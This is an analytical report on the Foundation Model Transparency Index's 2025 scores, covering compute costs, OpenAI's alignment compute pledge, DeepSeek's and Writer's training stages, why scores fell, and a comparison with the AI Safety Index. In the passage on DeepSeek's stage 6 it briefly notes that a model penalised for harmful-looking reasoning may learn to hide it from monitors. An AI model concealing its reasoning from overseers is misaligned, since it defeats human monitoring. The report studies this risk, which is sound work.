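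A bigger problem with the reading of Writer's answer is that it treats the whole $6 million as the cost of the final training run, but Writer called it simply "compute". The final run took 340,000 chip-hours by Writer's account, which would cost about $765,000 at IBM's price. For the run to have cost $6 million, Writer would have had to pay nearly $18 an hour for each chip. It is much more likely that the $6 million also paid for experiments, in which case the final run was about 10 per cent of the total cost. Its share of Writer's compute was even lower, at 4 per cent, based on Writer's FLOP figures.

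The difference between IBM's 20 per cent and Writer's 80 per cent may therefore come from the labels. On the more plausible readings, both companies spent more on other work than on the final run.

Writer also did not explain how it arrived at its figures, although the method is part of the criterion. The scorers were stricter with DeepSeek, which had multiplied V3's 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and had reported a further $294,000 for R1. They gave it a zero because it had not accounted for costs other than compute. But IBM used the same method, and its answer includes no wages or licence fees, even though it pays at least three data suppliers for licences. IBM's figure does include experiments, which DeepSeek's does not. That would have been a good reason to treat the two answers differently, but the scorers did not cite it.

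A market price also differs from what a developer paid. IBM owns the cluster it trained on, so its cost depends on what it paid for the chips, how long they last and how heavily they are used. Pricing chip-hours at a common rate, as the Index's example does, makes developers easier to compare. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the training runs alone come to about $0.8 million for Writer, $1.9 million for IBM and $6.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together. This comparison is narrow (IBM's figure probably covers only pretraining), but it is safer than comparing the reported totals.

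Wan and colleagues want the cost figure because it would help outsiders judge whether a developer can recover its spending as customers use the model. They note that the figure is very difficult to estimate from outside. IBM's $10 million is too low for that purpose because it leaves out salaries.

### A fifth of the compute for alignment

The best-known promise about internal allocation predates the indicator. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged to use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far on this work over the following four years.

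In May 2024 the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute had never come close to the promised 20 per cent. Leike and the unnamed sources are not neutral, but their accounts agree, and OpenAI could have responded by publishing the figure. The company scored zero on the allocation indicator in 2025.

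OpenAI's wording would have made the pledge hard to check even with good records. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so the promise did not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. Suppose a company had secured 100 units of compute and promised its alignment team a fifth of them over four years, or five units a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share would fall from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth. The company would have kept its promise, but many people who heard "20 per cent" would have expected a fifth of all its computing.

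The pledge also didn't specify how much compute the team would get each year, so a company could meet such a pledge by providing almost nothing for three years and the whole amount in the fourth. The reports from May 2024 are good evidence that the team was short of compute in its first ten months, but they don't prove that OpenAI would have missed a four-year total.

Outsiders can estimate how a developer broadly divides its spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to running models for users. By its estimate, final training runs made up only a minority of the research and development spending. In its answer, IBM reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, with 54 per cent of compute going to work on data mixtures and hyperparameters and 16 per cent to pretraining.

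Estimates like Epoch AI's cannot separate one research team's spending from another's. Financial reports and leaks may reveal how much a company spends on chips, but experiments on safety and on coding ability use the same chips at the same price. The best argument for this indicator is that only the developer knows which team ran which job. Of the three developers that earned the point, only Writer gave a figure for safety. That figure is 5 per cent if we count only "Alignment & Safety Auditing" and 15 per cent if we add red-teaming and evaluation, some of which may have tested the model's capabilities rather than its safety.

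### Making a share checkable

An allocation figure needs a denominator, a period and a definition of each team's work. None of the three answers includes all of them. These choices can change the figure substantially. For example, Birch's safety team used 35,000 of the 700,000 chip-hours that went into developing the model. Suppose that the team's tests ran at a quarter of the chips' peak speed, because they mostly generated text, and that Birch used another 2.1 million chip-hours that year to run its products.

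| What Birch counts | Safety share |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours for all development | 5% |
| FLOP for all development | 2.6% |
| Chip-hours for development and products | 1.3% |
| Chip-hours for all development, with reinforcement learning counted as safety work | 7.6% |

The largest share is about six times the smallest, although the safety team did the same work in every row. Birch could defend the last version by saying its reinforcement learning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but the same training also makes the model more helpful and easier to sell. A useful definition would therefore specify how to count work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. The simplest rule is to assign each job to the team that requested it and report shared training runs separately.

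The reporting period matters because teams' use of compute varies over time. Safety testing may be concentrated in the weeks before a release, so its share of compute in the final month could be several times its share for the year. The Index mentions a year only for developers without a clear allocation. If it asked every developer to report on the same 12 months, readers could compare developers and see whether a safety team's share rose or fell between editions.

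Developers probably already have the records needed to calculate each team's share of compute. Large clusters use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and the developer Writer says it used logs from such software to add up the compute used in its experiments. If the logs name the team behind each job, calculating the shares takes little more than addition.

Publishing the total is harder commercially, because most developers treat their compute as a secret. Percentages without a total reveal much less about a company's scale, which may make them easier to obtain, but outsiders can't check them. A developer that won't publish its total could let an independent auditor check the percentages against the scheduler's logs. The indicator doesn't require this, so a developer can earn the point with a few unverified round percentages.

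## Reporting development stages and their objectives

Two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce very different models, because the result also depends on what they train the models to do. The 2025 edition has two indicators for this. "Model stages" covers whether the developer discloses every stage of development. "Model objectives" covers whether, for each stage it describes, the developer states the learning objective or clearly explains how the stage changed the model.

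Wan and colleagues put these indicators in a group on methods, which they call largely the same as in earlier editions. That is true of the indicators on stages and objectives, but elsewhere in the group a question on training code has replaced the old ones on software frameworks and other dependencies.

### The criteria and the example answers

A separate indicator covers release stages and is easy to confuse with the one on model stages. The table paraphrases the criteria and example answers that Stanford CRFM's report on DeepSeek gives for all three indicators.

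| Indicator | What earns the point | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model stages | A clear and complete description of each identifiable step that substantially changed the model | Five stages: pretraining, supervised instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fine-tuning for particular fields, final safety alignment |
| Model objectives | For each stage, its intent, its mechanism (such as the loss function it minimises), or test results from before and after | Pretraining: predict the next token. Instruction tuning: correct and helpful answers. Human feedback: match people's preferences. Fine-tuning: better performance in fields such as code or law. Safety alignment: fewer harmful responses |
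| Release stages | A clear identification of the steps by which the model reached its users | Two weeks of internal testing, a month with selected business partners, a public preview with a waiting list, then general release |

Development stages, which change the model, are scored separately from release stages, which change who can use it. DeepSeek earned the points for model stages and objectives but not the one for release stages. It had announced a preview of R1 in November 2024, the full release in January 2025 and an upgrade in May 2025, but the scorers could not tell whether those were all the release stages.

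The three ways of describing an objective differ a lot in how much they tell the reader. Take the pretraining of Birch, the imaginary developer. Birch could give the intent ("to teach the model general knowledge of language") or test results from before and after. Or it could give the loss function, which for next-token prediction is the average over the training text of

−log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69, and at 90 per cent it is only 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the average down. Almost every developer of language models uses this loss for pretraining, so publishing it gives nothing away. For reinforcement learning, the choice of what to reward varies much more between developers, and a one-line statement of intent leaves out most of what a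 reader would want to know.

Developers used to do fairly well on these questions. In 2023, six of the ten described their development stages and five described their objectives. Bommasani and colleagues found that model objectives was the only upstream indicator among the 20 highest-scoring indicators in the May 2024 edition, probably in part because a bare statement of intent was enough to earn credit.

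### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek's answer is a good example of full disclosure. The Index's researchers compiled it from DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1. The table lists the stages in order.

| Stage | Data | Objective or reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | 14.8 trillion tokens, from web pages and e-books | Predict the next token |
| 2. Context extension | Texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, then 128,000 | Handle longer texts |
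| 3. First fine-tuning | Thousands of examples with long written-out reasoning | Give reinforcement learning a stable start and make the reasoning readable |
| 4. First reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems | Reason better |
| 5. Second fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples, some selected from the output of the stage 4 model and some taken from V3's fine-tuning data | Lay the basis for both reasoning and other abilities |
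| 6. Second reinforcement learning | Prompts of every kind | Be more helpful and less harmful, and refine the reasoning further |

DeepSeek added stage 3 because of problems with an earlier experiment, R1-Zero, in which it had applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To get better starting examples, DeepSeek prompted models to write detailed answers in which they checked their own work. It also collected readable outputs from R1-Zero and had people tidy up the results. Each example ended with a summary for the user.

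For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for one answer, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem. The one correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for the correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are correct, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

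The formula does not show what earns a reward. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains that the rewards in stage 4 came mainly from automatic checks of the answers, but the passage quoted in the Index's report describes the stage only as "reasoning-oriented". This description earns the developer the point because a statement of intent satisfies the criterion.

The passage on stage 6 is more specific. DeepSeek judged harmlessness on the model's whole response, both the written-out reasoning and the final summary. Safety researchers who read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would want to know this, because a model penalised for harmful-looking reasoning may learn not to write it down. DeepSeek could have omitted this detail and still earned the objectives point. On another indicator, the scorers found the same account too vague because DeepSeek had not said which risks this training was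 meant to reduce.

### Which stages changed the released model?

After stage 4, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate new examples and kept the good ones, a technique called rejection sampling. It then went back to V3-Base, the version of V3 from before any fine-tuning, and ran stages 5 and 6 from there. The weights it released therefore never went through stages 3 and 4.

The notes define a stage as a step that substantially changes "the model". Read strictly, this would exclude stages 3 and 4, which changed a different model that DeepSeek used to produce data. But omitting them would make the list a worse description of how DeepSeek made R1, because it would leave out the source of the 800,000 reasoning examples that R1 learned from in stage 5. Those examples come to only about 4 billion tokens, or one for every 3,700 in pretraining, yet they probably account for much of the difference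 between R1 and V3.

The quoted passage also includes two stages that belong to another model, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into V3. R1 branched off before those steps and used only some of the fine-tuning data from them. The scorers noted that the passage covered several stages "spanning the development of V3 and R1" and did not separate the two.

### Grading a vague answer

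Suppose that Birch's whole answer was "We built the model in two stages, pretraining and post-training."

This answer should get zero for model stages. Birch's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two separate steps that each changed the model substantially. It should also get zero for objectives, because it does not say what either stage was for.

Birch could dispute the first zero by arguing that it regards post-training as one continuous process. According to the notes, the scorers recognise that developers "conceptualize the stages differently". But the example answer splits the same kind of work into four stages, which counts against this argument.

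Suppose Birch added a second sentence: "Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token, and post-training makes it helpful and harmless." Its answer to the stages question would be no more complete, but it would have a good claim to the objectives point. That indicator covers only the stages a developer describes, and Birch has given a mechanism for pretraining and an intent for post-training.

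| Answer | Model stages | Model objectives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's six stages | 1 | 1 |
| "Pretraining and post-training" | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with one purpose for each | 0 | Probably 1 |

A developer could therefore earn the objectives point with a two-stage answer that discloses much less than DeepSeek's. This matters even if no developer has given such an answer, because a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell how many stages a developer described to earn a 1.

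### Why Writer earned only one of the two points

The company Writer had the reverse result, earning the point for stages but not the one for objectives. According to Stanford CRFM's report on Writer, the company listed pretraining, fine-tuning for business use, and direct preference optimisation. It divided pretraining into a broad phase and one that refined the model for particular domains.

In direct preference optimisation, annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The loss for one pair is

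−log σ(β × (a − b))

where a is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, b is the same for the rejected answer, β is a setting that the developer chooses, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly. Writer used 20 million pairs, and elsewhere in its report it says that annotators ranked answers by helpfulness, factual accuracy and how well they matched what the user wanted.

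The scorers withheld the objectives point because they thought Writer had given general aims for the whole process, such as accuracy and reliability, and had explained how it carried out each step but not why. This reason does not quite fit the criterion, which accepts a mechanism in place of an intent. For the last stage, Writer gave both, naming a method with a known loss function and saying that the purpose was to align the model with users' expectations. It also said that fine-tuning was meant to adapt the model to fields such as finance, healthcare and law.

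The zero is still defensible because Writer never says what the model was learning to do during pretraining. Its paragraph on that stage is about data quality and the protection of personal information. Since the criterion applies to every stage described, one missing objective is enough to lose the point.

Writer could easily have earned this point by copying the example answer, which gives next-token prediction as the objective of pretraining. In its answer on basic model properties, the company says that it trained the model by self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the text itself without labels, but the scorers apparently did not count that here. They were more generous with DeepSeek, giving it credit for a description of token prediction that is in the V3 paper but not in the passage they quoted. The difference may come from who prepared the reports. When the researchers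 compile an answer themselves, they look for evidence wherever they can find it, but a company that submits its own report is expected to put the evidence in the relevant answer.

### Can anyone check that a list is complete?

The stages criterion requires a developer to disclose all stages, but an outsider usually cannot confirm that it has. Suppose Birch ran an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers likely to keep users chatting, and left it out of its report. The remaining list of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would look normal, and Birch would earn both points.

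Publishing the weights would not expose the omission. Weights are the end result of training and carry no record of the steps, so a researcher might find that the model prolongs conversations without being able to show that Birch trained it to. Training code would help more, but the criterion for code access does not require the released code to match what the developer used internally. (DeepSeek and Writer both scored zero on that indicator anyway.)

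The best check available is to compare the list with the developer's other answers. DeepSeek's are mostly consistent with its list. In describing what it trained R1 to do, DeepSeek mentions two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, which matches the table above. But two points remain unresolved.

DeepSeek mentions a "cooldown phase" in pretraining only when it denies deliberately using text from OpenAI's models in that phase. A cooldown is a final stretch of pretraining in which the developer makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, often using specially chosen data. Some developers call such a phase midtraining and treat it as a separate stage.

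The other is the May 2025 upgrade. DeepSeek's change log shows the model's score on a mathematics competition rising from 70.0 to 87.5 per cent, and a gain that large almost certainly required further training. The list of stages ends with the original R1, although the Index's report also links to the upgraded version as a place to get the model.

Writer's list of stages has similar gaps. The company trained its model on 200 million pairs of images and text and 15 million scanned documents, but the list does not identify the stage at which the model learned to handle images. Writer also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback in its answers on compute and staffing, but does not list it as a stage. Perhaps Writer tried the method only in experiments, or uses the name loosely to include direct preference optimisation. Either would explain the omission, but it is unclear from the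 published report which is right.

Much of this depends on where a developer draws the line between stages, and none of it shows that DeepSeek or Writer hid anything. Writer separated the later, more specialised part of pretraining from the rest, while DeepSeek treated pretraining as a single stage despite the cooldown, and both earned the point. Comparing the number of stages across developers is therefore close to meaningless.

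The scorers were also much stricter about completeness for release stages than for development stages. They gave DeepSeek a zero for release stages because its announcements did not establish the full set, but for development stages they accepted that the papers listed "several". The different scores may well be right, since the papers are far more detailed than the announcements. However, the scorers did not address whether the list was complete when they explained the development-stage score.

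Together, the two indicators give developers some reason to list fewer stages. Suppose scorers accept each stage's objective nine times out of ten, independently of the others. A developer that lists five stages then has a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of earning the objectives point, while one that lists two has an 81 per cent chance. A developer could lose the stages point by submitting a very short list, but probably not by merging two similar stages.

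The researchers could make omissions riskier by changing the criterion slightly, to ask each developer to state that no other training changed the released weights and to name any other models it trained to produce data. Outsiders still could not verify the statement when the developer made it. But if an employee or a later paper revealed an undisclosed stage, the developer would have made a false statement. Under the present rules, it could say that it had drawn the boundaries between stages differently.

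## Why scores fell in 2025, and what can be compared

The average score fell by 17 points, from 57.93 in the May 2024 edition to 40.69 in December 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presents this as an overall decline in disclosure. Stanford University (2025) was more careful, noting in its announcement of the results that the criteria had changed. Wan and colleagues add that the two editions also differ in the companies and models they cover and in how the reports were compiled. The average could therefore have fallen even if no company had become more secretive.

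| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | – | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
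| Alibaba | – | 26 | – | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | – | Researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | – | Researchers |

One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28. These scores are probably left over from an earlier draft, because they would make the average 40.23 instead of the published 40.69.

### Only nine questions stayed the same

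Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new and nine are unchanged from 2024. The other 36 are rewritten, split or merged versions of old indicators.

Merging questions can lower a score without any change in what a developer publishes. In 2024 a model's input types, output types, components, size and architecture were five separate questions. In 2025 they became a single question that a developer must answer in full. A developer that disclosed only the input and output types would have earned two points in 2024 and none in 2025. The average score on basic facts about the model was 89 per cent in 2024. The average on the topic that replaced it in 2025, which also covers matters such as the model's speed, was 38 per cent. The average on capabilities fell from 89 to 40 per cent, partly because the new edition includes a question on how far the test questions overlap with the training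 data, which no developer disclosed adequately.

Other changes made points easier to earn. Four questions about a model's effects on the world, such as which market sectors it affected, received no answer from any developer in 2024. The researchers replaced most of these with questions about the products that use the model and their users, and the average impact score rose from 15 to 29 per cent. Developers can now also earn some points by explaining that another party holds the information.

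It is hard to tell whether the new questions are harder overall. The best test would be to rescore the 2024 reports under the 2025 criteria, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing this. They compare developers' answers on the nine unchanged indicators, but give examples rather than an average. Even an average would cover only nine questions, which may not be typical.

### A different set of companies

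The nine developers scored in both editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points. The rest of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from changes in which developers were scored.

| Group and year | Average | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers, 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine that stayed, 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
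| All 13 developers, 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five developers that left the Index after 2024 (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the group behind StarCoder) had averaged about 63. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The change in line-up therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point fall.

Even the 6-point figure depends heavily on a few companies. Excluding Mistral reduces the average fall to 2.3 points, while excluding IBM and Writer raises it to 14.6. The median change among the nine returning developers was a loss of 6 points, and seven of them scored lower, so it is fair to say that the typical returning developer's score fell moderately.

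All nine developers also had a new flagship model. Mistral's fall of 37 points shows how much this can matter. In 2024 the company put forward Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights it had released. In 2025 it submitted no report, and the researchers scored it on Medium 3, whose weights it keeps private. Its upstream score fell from 15 to zero. Mistral may well have become more secretive about its main products, but the 2024 score is for a model that Mistral chose, and the 2025 score is for one that the researchers chose.

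Six developers have been in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score was 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 result as a return to 2023 levels. That fits the overall averages fairly well (37 in 2023 and 41 in 2025), but these six still averaged about 7 points more in 2025 than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI were the top two of the six in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 Labs went from fifth to first.

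### Who prepared the report

In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that sent them reports, and 74 per cent of those they asked did so. In 2025 only seven of 23 companies (30 per cent) agreed to submit reports, and the researchers also scored six that did not. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and several others declined and received no score. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

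If the researchers had kept the 2024 rule, the 2025 average would have covered only the seven developers that submitted reports. It would have been 54.1, and the reported fall would have been less than 4 points. Those seven also submitted reports in 2024, when they averaged 56.0, so their average fell by less than 2 points.

The researchers had a reason to drop the rule. If an index leaves out every company that refuses to take part, its average can stay high while most of the industry stops answering. Scoring those companies gives a better picture of the industry in 2025, but it makes the scores harder to compare with those from 2024.

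The six developers whose reports the research team prepared averaged 25.0, a little under half the average of the seven that prepared their own. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company can include unpublished facts in its own report, whereas the researchers can find only what is public. Companies that decline to write a report may also be less willing to disclose information in general.

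In support of the first explanation, they report that only developers that prepared their own reports scored on 59 per cent of the upstream indicators, compared with 17 per cent of the model indicators and 22 per cent of the downstream ones. An organisation chart, for example, is rarely public unless somebody asks for it. But because IBM prepared its own report and satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, the 59 per cent is just the share that none of the six developers without their own reports satisfied. It shows how little those six had published about how they build their models, but not how much they would have disclosed if they had prepared reports.

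To test the second explanation, the researchers looked at six indicators where a private fact cannot earn the point because the developer must have released something publicly:

- code for training and running the model
- the model's weights
- a change log
- terms of use
- the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer
- documentation on responsible use

Developers with company-prepared reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and those with team-prepared reports averaged 3.5. The two groups should have scored about the same here if only the reporting method mattered, and the gap should have been about as wide as on the whole Index if only willingness mattered. There was a gap, but it was smaller than on the whole Index, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

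All 13 developers earned the points for a change log and terms of use, which weakens the test. These two indicators cannot distinguish willing companies from unwilling ones, and they make the groups look more alike. On the other four indicators, the first group averaged 2.6 points and the second 1.5, or 64 and 38 per cent. That gap of 26 percentage points is nearly as wide as the 29-point gap on the whole Index. Willingness may therefore explain more of the difference than the six-indicator averages suggest, although four indicators and 13 companies are too few to be sure.

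Anthropic is an exception. It stopped preparing its own report in 2025 but discussed its scores at length with the researchers, and its total fell by only 5 points. It still outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which had all prepared their own reports. This comparison is fairly safe because not preparing a report probably lowered Anthropic's score relative to theirs. Amazon's 7-point lead over DeepSeek is harder to interpret, because Amazon could add unpublished facts to its report and the gap could easily disappear if DeepSeek did the same.

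### Facts that developers stopped giving

Some developers did disclose less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024 as the compute provider for its flagship model, GPT-4, but named no provider in 2025 for its new flagship, o3. AI21 Labs had reported training Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens, but it did not disclose the size of Jamba's training data. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and not the number.

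These companies' silence about their newer models makes it harder to learn how they build them, even though they did not withdraw anything they had already published. Meta is the clearest case. It published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4, and it lost points on disclosure of its training stages, its training objectives and the instructions it gives to people who create data, among other things. Llama 4's weights are public, so Meta cannot have been trying to keep the model itself from its rivals.

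Compute is one of the few topics whose questions changed little, so it allows a better comparison over time. The table shows how many compute indicators each of the six long-standing developers satisfied.

| Developer | 2023 (out of 7) | 2024 (out of 7) | 2025 (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 2 |
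| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of available points | 14% | 33% | 11% |

None of the six developers earned a point on the three questions added in 2025: total compute including experiments, water use, and internal compute allocation. Without those questions, the 2025 share rises to 17 per cent, still about half the 2024 share.

The six companies are the same in both years, and all but Anthropic prepared their own reports both times, so neither the choice of companies nor the reporting method explains this fall. Stricter grading may explain some of Meta's loss, because Meta still published its chip-hours and the power its chips draw. It does not explain the loss at AI21 Labs, which stopped giving figures for compute and energy. The fall among these six companies is better evidence of a real decline than the fall in the overall average, but it is limited to a few of them. AI21 Labs and Meta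 lost seven of the nine points lost by members of the group.

### What a total hides

Under yes-or-no scoring, an answer that narrowly misses the criterion gets the same result as no answer. Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 pieces of new information in the 2024 reports, and about one in seven earned no point. Some companies, for example, said their data workers earned more than the local minimum wage but did not disclose the wage. That assurance is more useful to a reader than nothing, although the researchers had good reason to ask for more.

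The same scoring also hides declines in disclosure that stay above the threshold. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's TPU v4 chips. In 2025 it gave only an approximate total for three types of chip and a rough split between the two makers, but its score did not change.

With only two possible scores, a change counts for a whole point if it crosses the threshold and for nothing otherwise. Small year-to-year changes in a developer's total are therefore poor evidence that its conduct has changed. Some other indices give partial credit, which reduces this problem but requires more judgement from the scorers.

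The total also gives every indicator the same weight, so publishing a change log counts as much as publishing the amount of training compute. Different weights would be hard to agree on, because a regulator and a business customer need different facts. The next table shows how much the weights matter for five developers in the middle of the ranking. It gives their results first with the nine compute indicators counted twice, and then with equal weight for each of the 15 main topics for which Wan and colleagues publish averages. Those topics cover 89 of the 100 indicators.

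| Developer | Published total | Compute counted twice (out of 109) | Main topics weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 41 | 42 | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 40 | 42% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 35 | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 36 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 33 | 37% |

DeepSeek overtakes OpenAI when compute gets double weight. When every topic gets equal weight, Amazon overtakes Google and Meta overtakes DeepSeek. The same four developers, led by IBM, are at the top on all three measures, and Mistral, xAI and Midjourney are at the bottom. Readers can rely on these broad groups, but the order in the middle depends on weights that nobody has justified.

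Averages for groups of companies are also fragile because each group is small and IBM's score is so high. The five developers that release their flagship model's weights averaged 50, while the eight that do not averaged 35. Without IBM, the open-weight average drops to 39, and most of the apparent advantage of openness disappears.

### Comparing answers instead of totals

DeepSeek and Meta had similar total scores, 32 and 31, but earned their points in quite different areas. DeepSeek satisfied four of the nine compute indicators, while Meta satisfied two. Meta satisfied four of the five indicators on protections for people who build on or use the model, while DeepSeek satisfied none.

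Wan and colleagues measure how similar two developers' results are with the simple matching coefficient:

SMC = (indicators both satisfied + indicators neither satisfied) / 100

For Anthropic and OpenAI the coefficient is 0.85, so they received the same score on 85 indicators and different scores on 15. OpenAI earned two points that Anthropic did not, for its programme that rewards people for reporting flaws and for its policy on deleting user data. Anthropic must therefore have earned 13 that OpenAI did not, which matches the 11-point gap between their totals. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more, so its lead does not depend on how a reader weights most of the questions.

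Two companies that disclose nothing match perfectly, so a high coefficient does not always mean that both disclosed much. Each pair's total scores and coefficient are enough to calculate how many points the two companies have in common.

| Pair | Both satisfied | Only one satisfied | Neither satisfied | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney and xAI | 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.88 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 33 | 15 | 52 | 0.85 |
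| Amazon and Google | 31 | 18 | 51 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek and Meta | 17 | 29 | 54 | 0.71 |
| AI21 Labs and Writer | 49 | 40 | 11 | 0.60 |

Midjourney and xAI have the highest coefficient in the table and each scored 14, but they earned only eight of those points on the same indicators. As Wan and colleagues note, two companies with scores that low were bound to match on at least 72 indicators. A fairer measure of similarity counts only the indicators that at least one of the pair satisfied. Anthropic and OpenAI share 69 per cent of these, compared with only 40 per cent for Midjourney and xAI.

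AI21 Labs and Writer have the lowest coefficient of these pairs, although their totals are only 6 points apart. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for data acquisition and 2 of the 9 for compute, while Writer earned 7 for data acquisition and all 9 for compute. Someone studying the copyright status of training data would learn more from AI21 Labs, and someone studying energy use would learn more from Writer, although Writer's compute figures also have problems.

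Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum coordinates its members' answers, although Anthropic's results resemble OpenAI's, Amazon's resemble Google's, and all four companies are members. Meta is also a member, and its results differ considerably from those of the other four.

### No 2026 edition so far

No fourth edition appears to have come out by mid-October 2026. On 13 October, the Brazilian business magazine Exame published *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which describes the Index as in its third edition and advises caution in interpreting the fall in scores from 2024. The paper by Wan and colleagues appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so some citations date the December 2025 scores to that year.

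If the researchers keep most of the 2025 questions, the next edition will allow the first year-on-year comparison under those criteria. The comparison would be most useful if they also published the average for returning developers beside the overall average, and separated the companies that prepared their own reports from those that did not, both of which they already have the data to do.

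## Letter grades and partial credit in other indices

The Index gave both Meta and OpenAI a zero for disclosure of training compute, although Meta published its chip-hours and OpenAI published nothing on the subject. Some other indices use experts' letter grades or give partial credit for incomplete answers, and would have scored the two companies differently.

### How a panel arrives at a C+

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades assigned by experts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

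An indicator in this index is a topic on which the institute's staff collect facts, not a pass-or-fail question. One indicator covers system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. The staff noted whether each company publishes these prompts and for which models. They gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks, interviews and news reports.

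The institute also emailed the companies a mostly multiple-choice survey about practices they rarely describe in public. Sixteen of its 34 questions concern whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute publishes the replies in full, so the survey can make private information public, as company-prepared reports do for the Index.

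Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They had a short description of what each letter means, but they decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and so on, with 0.3 added or subtracted for a plus or minus). It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Companies have no formal chance to contest their grades, although the institute invites corrections by email.

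The table sets the results beside each company's compute score in the December 2025 edition of the Index.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Compute indicators met in the Index (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 2 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Not scored |
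| Alibaba | 0.87 | D− | D | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | 0 |

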